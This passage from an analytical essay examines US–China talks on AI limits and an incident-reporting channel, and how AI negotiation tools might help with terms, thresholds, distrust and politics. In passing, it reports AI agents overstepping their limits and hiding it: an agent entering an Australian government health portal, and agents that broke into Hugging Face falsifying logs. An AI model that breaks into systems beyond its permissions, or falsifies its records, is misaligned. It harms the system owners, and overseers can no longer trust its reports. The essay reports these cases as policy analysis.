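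Americans have a similar suspicion about China. Past talks on trade and hacking produced agreements that Washington later thought had put American companies at a disadvantage. According to the Los Angeles Times, Beijing has often won larger concessions by stressing how far behind it is. Daniel Remler, who took part in the Geneva talks, doubts that China is as uninterested in AGI as it claims. He thinks it has fallen behind because it lacks computing power, not because it chose a different goal.

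The talks are more likely to mislead the public about the race than to mislead either government. Neither government has promised to slow down, and the United States tightened its chip rules three days before the Shenzhen meeting, so each can see that the other is still racing. But a government facing public demands for a pause can point to the talks as proof that it is acting. AI could make this easier by producing a steady supply of technical papers and draft clauses that keep negotiators busy without requiring a decision.

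Rivals can also benefit from talking while they race. The United States and the Soviet Union set up a hotline in 1963 and kept building missiles. A hotline can prevent an accidental war without slowing an arms race, so it should not count as evidence of restraint. Better evidence would be a step that requires a sacrifice, such as delaying the release of a dangerous model or letting the other side check a claim about it.

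### Which obstacles AI tools could reduce

Officials and analysts have described what makes the talks difficult without mentioning AI negotiation tools. Any claim about how such tools could address each obstacle is therefore an inference.

#### Terms and thresholds

AI negotiation tools would probably help most with terms and thresholds. According to the White House, Trump and Xi agreed to call AI "super intelligence", but China's foreign ministry said only that it respected the American wording (Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*). A limit on "super intelligence" could therefore cover every chatbot if the term means all AI, or perhaps nothing yet built if it has its usual meaning of AI that far surpasses humans.

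Chinese also uses one word, *anquan*, for both safety and security. In English accounts of the Shenzhen meeting, Xi wanted to guard against AI's "safety risks" according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), and its "security risks" according to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). An American official might take "safety risks" to mean accidents and "security risks" to mean attacks. Good interpreters know this, but AI could check every use of the word across hundreds of pages.

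Thresholds are harder. Two analysts who spoke to VOA had different ideas of what the incident channel would cover. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, thought that one likely trigger was an AI agent gaining unauthorised access to systems in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expected a focus on serious physical or economic harm. Here is how each rule, used alone, would treat four incidents:

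| Incident | Unauthorised access by an agent | Serious harm |
|---|---|---|
| An agent enters a foreign government database but damages nothing | Report | Don't report |
| An accidental AI cyberattack shuts down a foreign hospital | Report | Report |
| AI trading systems cause a market crash | Don't report | Report |
| Thieves steal an advanced model | Don't report | Unclear |

The first case resembles a real one, in which an OpenAI agent entered an Australian government health data portal. A language model could apply each draft rule to thousands of invented incidents and show negotiators where their readings differ, so they could settle these cases before an emergency. But Triolo notes that both governments would first need to make their own AI companies report serious incidents, which no drafting tool can do.

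#### Distrust of motives

Agreeing on a definition would not make either side believe the other's reports. Suppose AI agents operating from China break into American infrastructure, and US officials think there is a 20% chance that the attack is deliberate. Suppose also that China would report 80% of accidents and pass off 20% of deliberate attacks as accidents. A prompt report would then lower the American estimate to about 6%, while silence would raise it to 50%. If China claimed that every deliberate attack was an accident, a report would leave the estimate at about 24% and would not reassure US officials.

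An AI auditor could help by checking the agents' records against the report. But even an honest government might hand over false records if its agents had falsified them. The agents that broke into Hugging Face tried to hide their actions by falsifying logs, according to Reuters reporting cited by VOA.

Distrust about long-term aims is harder to reduce. Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese technology at the Carnegie Endowment, told the Los Angeles Times that people in Washington wonder whether China's focus on practical applications is a bluff to cover a secret AGI programme. An auditor could confirm that a known data centre was not training an AGI system, but could not rule out a hidden data centre.

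#### Protecting secrets

A country that reports an AI accident may reveal what its systems can do or where its infrastructure is weak. Triolo thinks the channel will last only if it protects sensitive information. An AI auditor might confirm that an intrusion was accidental and that the developer had stopped it, without releasing the full records. Both governments would still have to trust the auditor, which is also the main difficulty in monitoring a pause. People could probably agree on a short standard message for a simple incident channel without any AI.

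#### Domestic politics

Trump's commerce secretary has favoured selling American chips to China, while Bessent has taken a harder line (WGCU). Trump rejected new guardrails in September, then announced joint ones in November. An AI delegate that learned the American position from his September statements would have been out of date by November.

Scenario analysis could help officials find clauses that most of the government would accept, or predict which department would object, but someone would still have to decide whose view should prevail. A faster negotiation would not necessarily help a president who has to win over a divided cabinet and Congress before he can carry out a deal.

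#### The wish to lead

Chan thinks Trump's confidence in the American lead in AI makes him more willing to allow talks, but it also gives him a reason to refuse limits. If China hopes to catch up, it has a reason to refuse them too.

A mediator might look for a trade that leaves both sides better off. Suppose restrictions on China's open models would benefit the United States by 4 points and set China back by 2, while access to better chips would benefit China by 3 and set the United States back by 2. Neither government would make its concession for nothing, but the exchange would leave the United States ahead by 2 and China by 1. MacCarthy and Schonander specifically advise against this kind of bargain, and the United States kept chip controls out of its September proposal. Chip controls, which China raised in Geneva, are therefore not open to discussion, so a mediator cannot include them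 in a trade.

### How diplomats have used AI and computer models

Some experiments, none of them concerning limits on AI, have gone beyond the summaries and scenario models that Vaswani describes. In 2020, UN envoys for Yemen and Libya consulted hundreds of people online at once, using software that sorts written answers. The Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, has experimented with using a language model trained on peace treaties to look for possible areas of agreement over the war in Ukraine.

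An older case is closer to mediation. In the late 1970s, countries negotiating the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea disagreed about how much companies should pay to mine the seabed. Poorer countries wanted high fees, and the countries whose companies would do the mining wanted low ones. Researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology had built a computer model of the costs and profits of a mining project, and delegates used it to test their proposals. James Sebenius, who worked on the negotiations for the United States, recounts in *The Computer as Mediator* (1981) that the model helped them agree on financial terms.

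The seabed model came from an American university, but delegates from other countries could question its makers, and its results did not simply favour the American position. A shared set of test incidents for the US–China channel could work in much the same way. The model could not settle the political disagreements, however, and the United States refused to sign the finished convention in 1982 because of the convention's rules on seabed mining.
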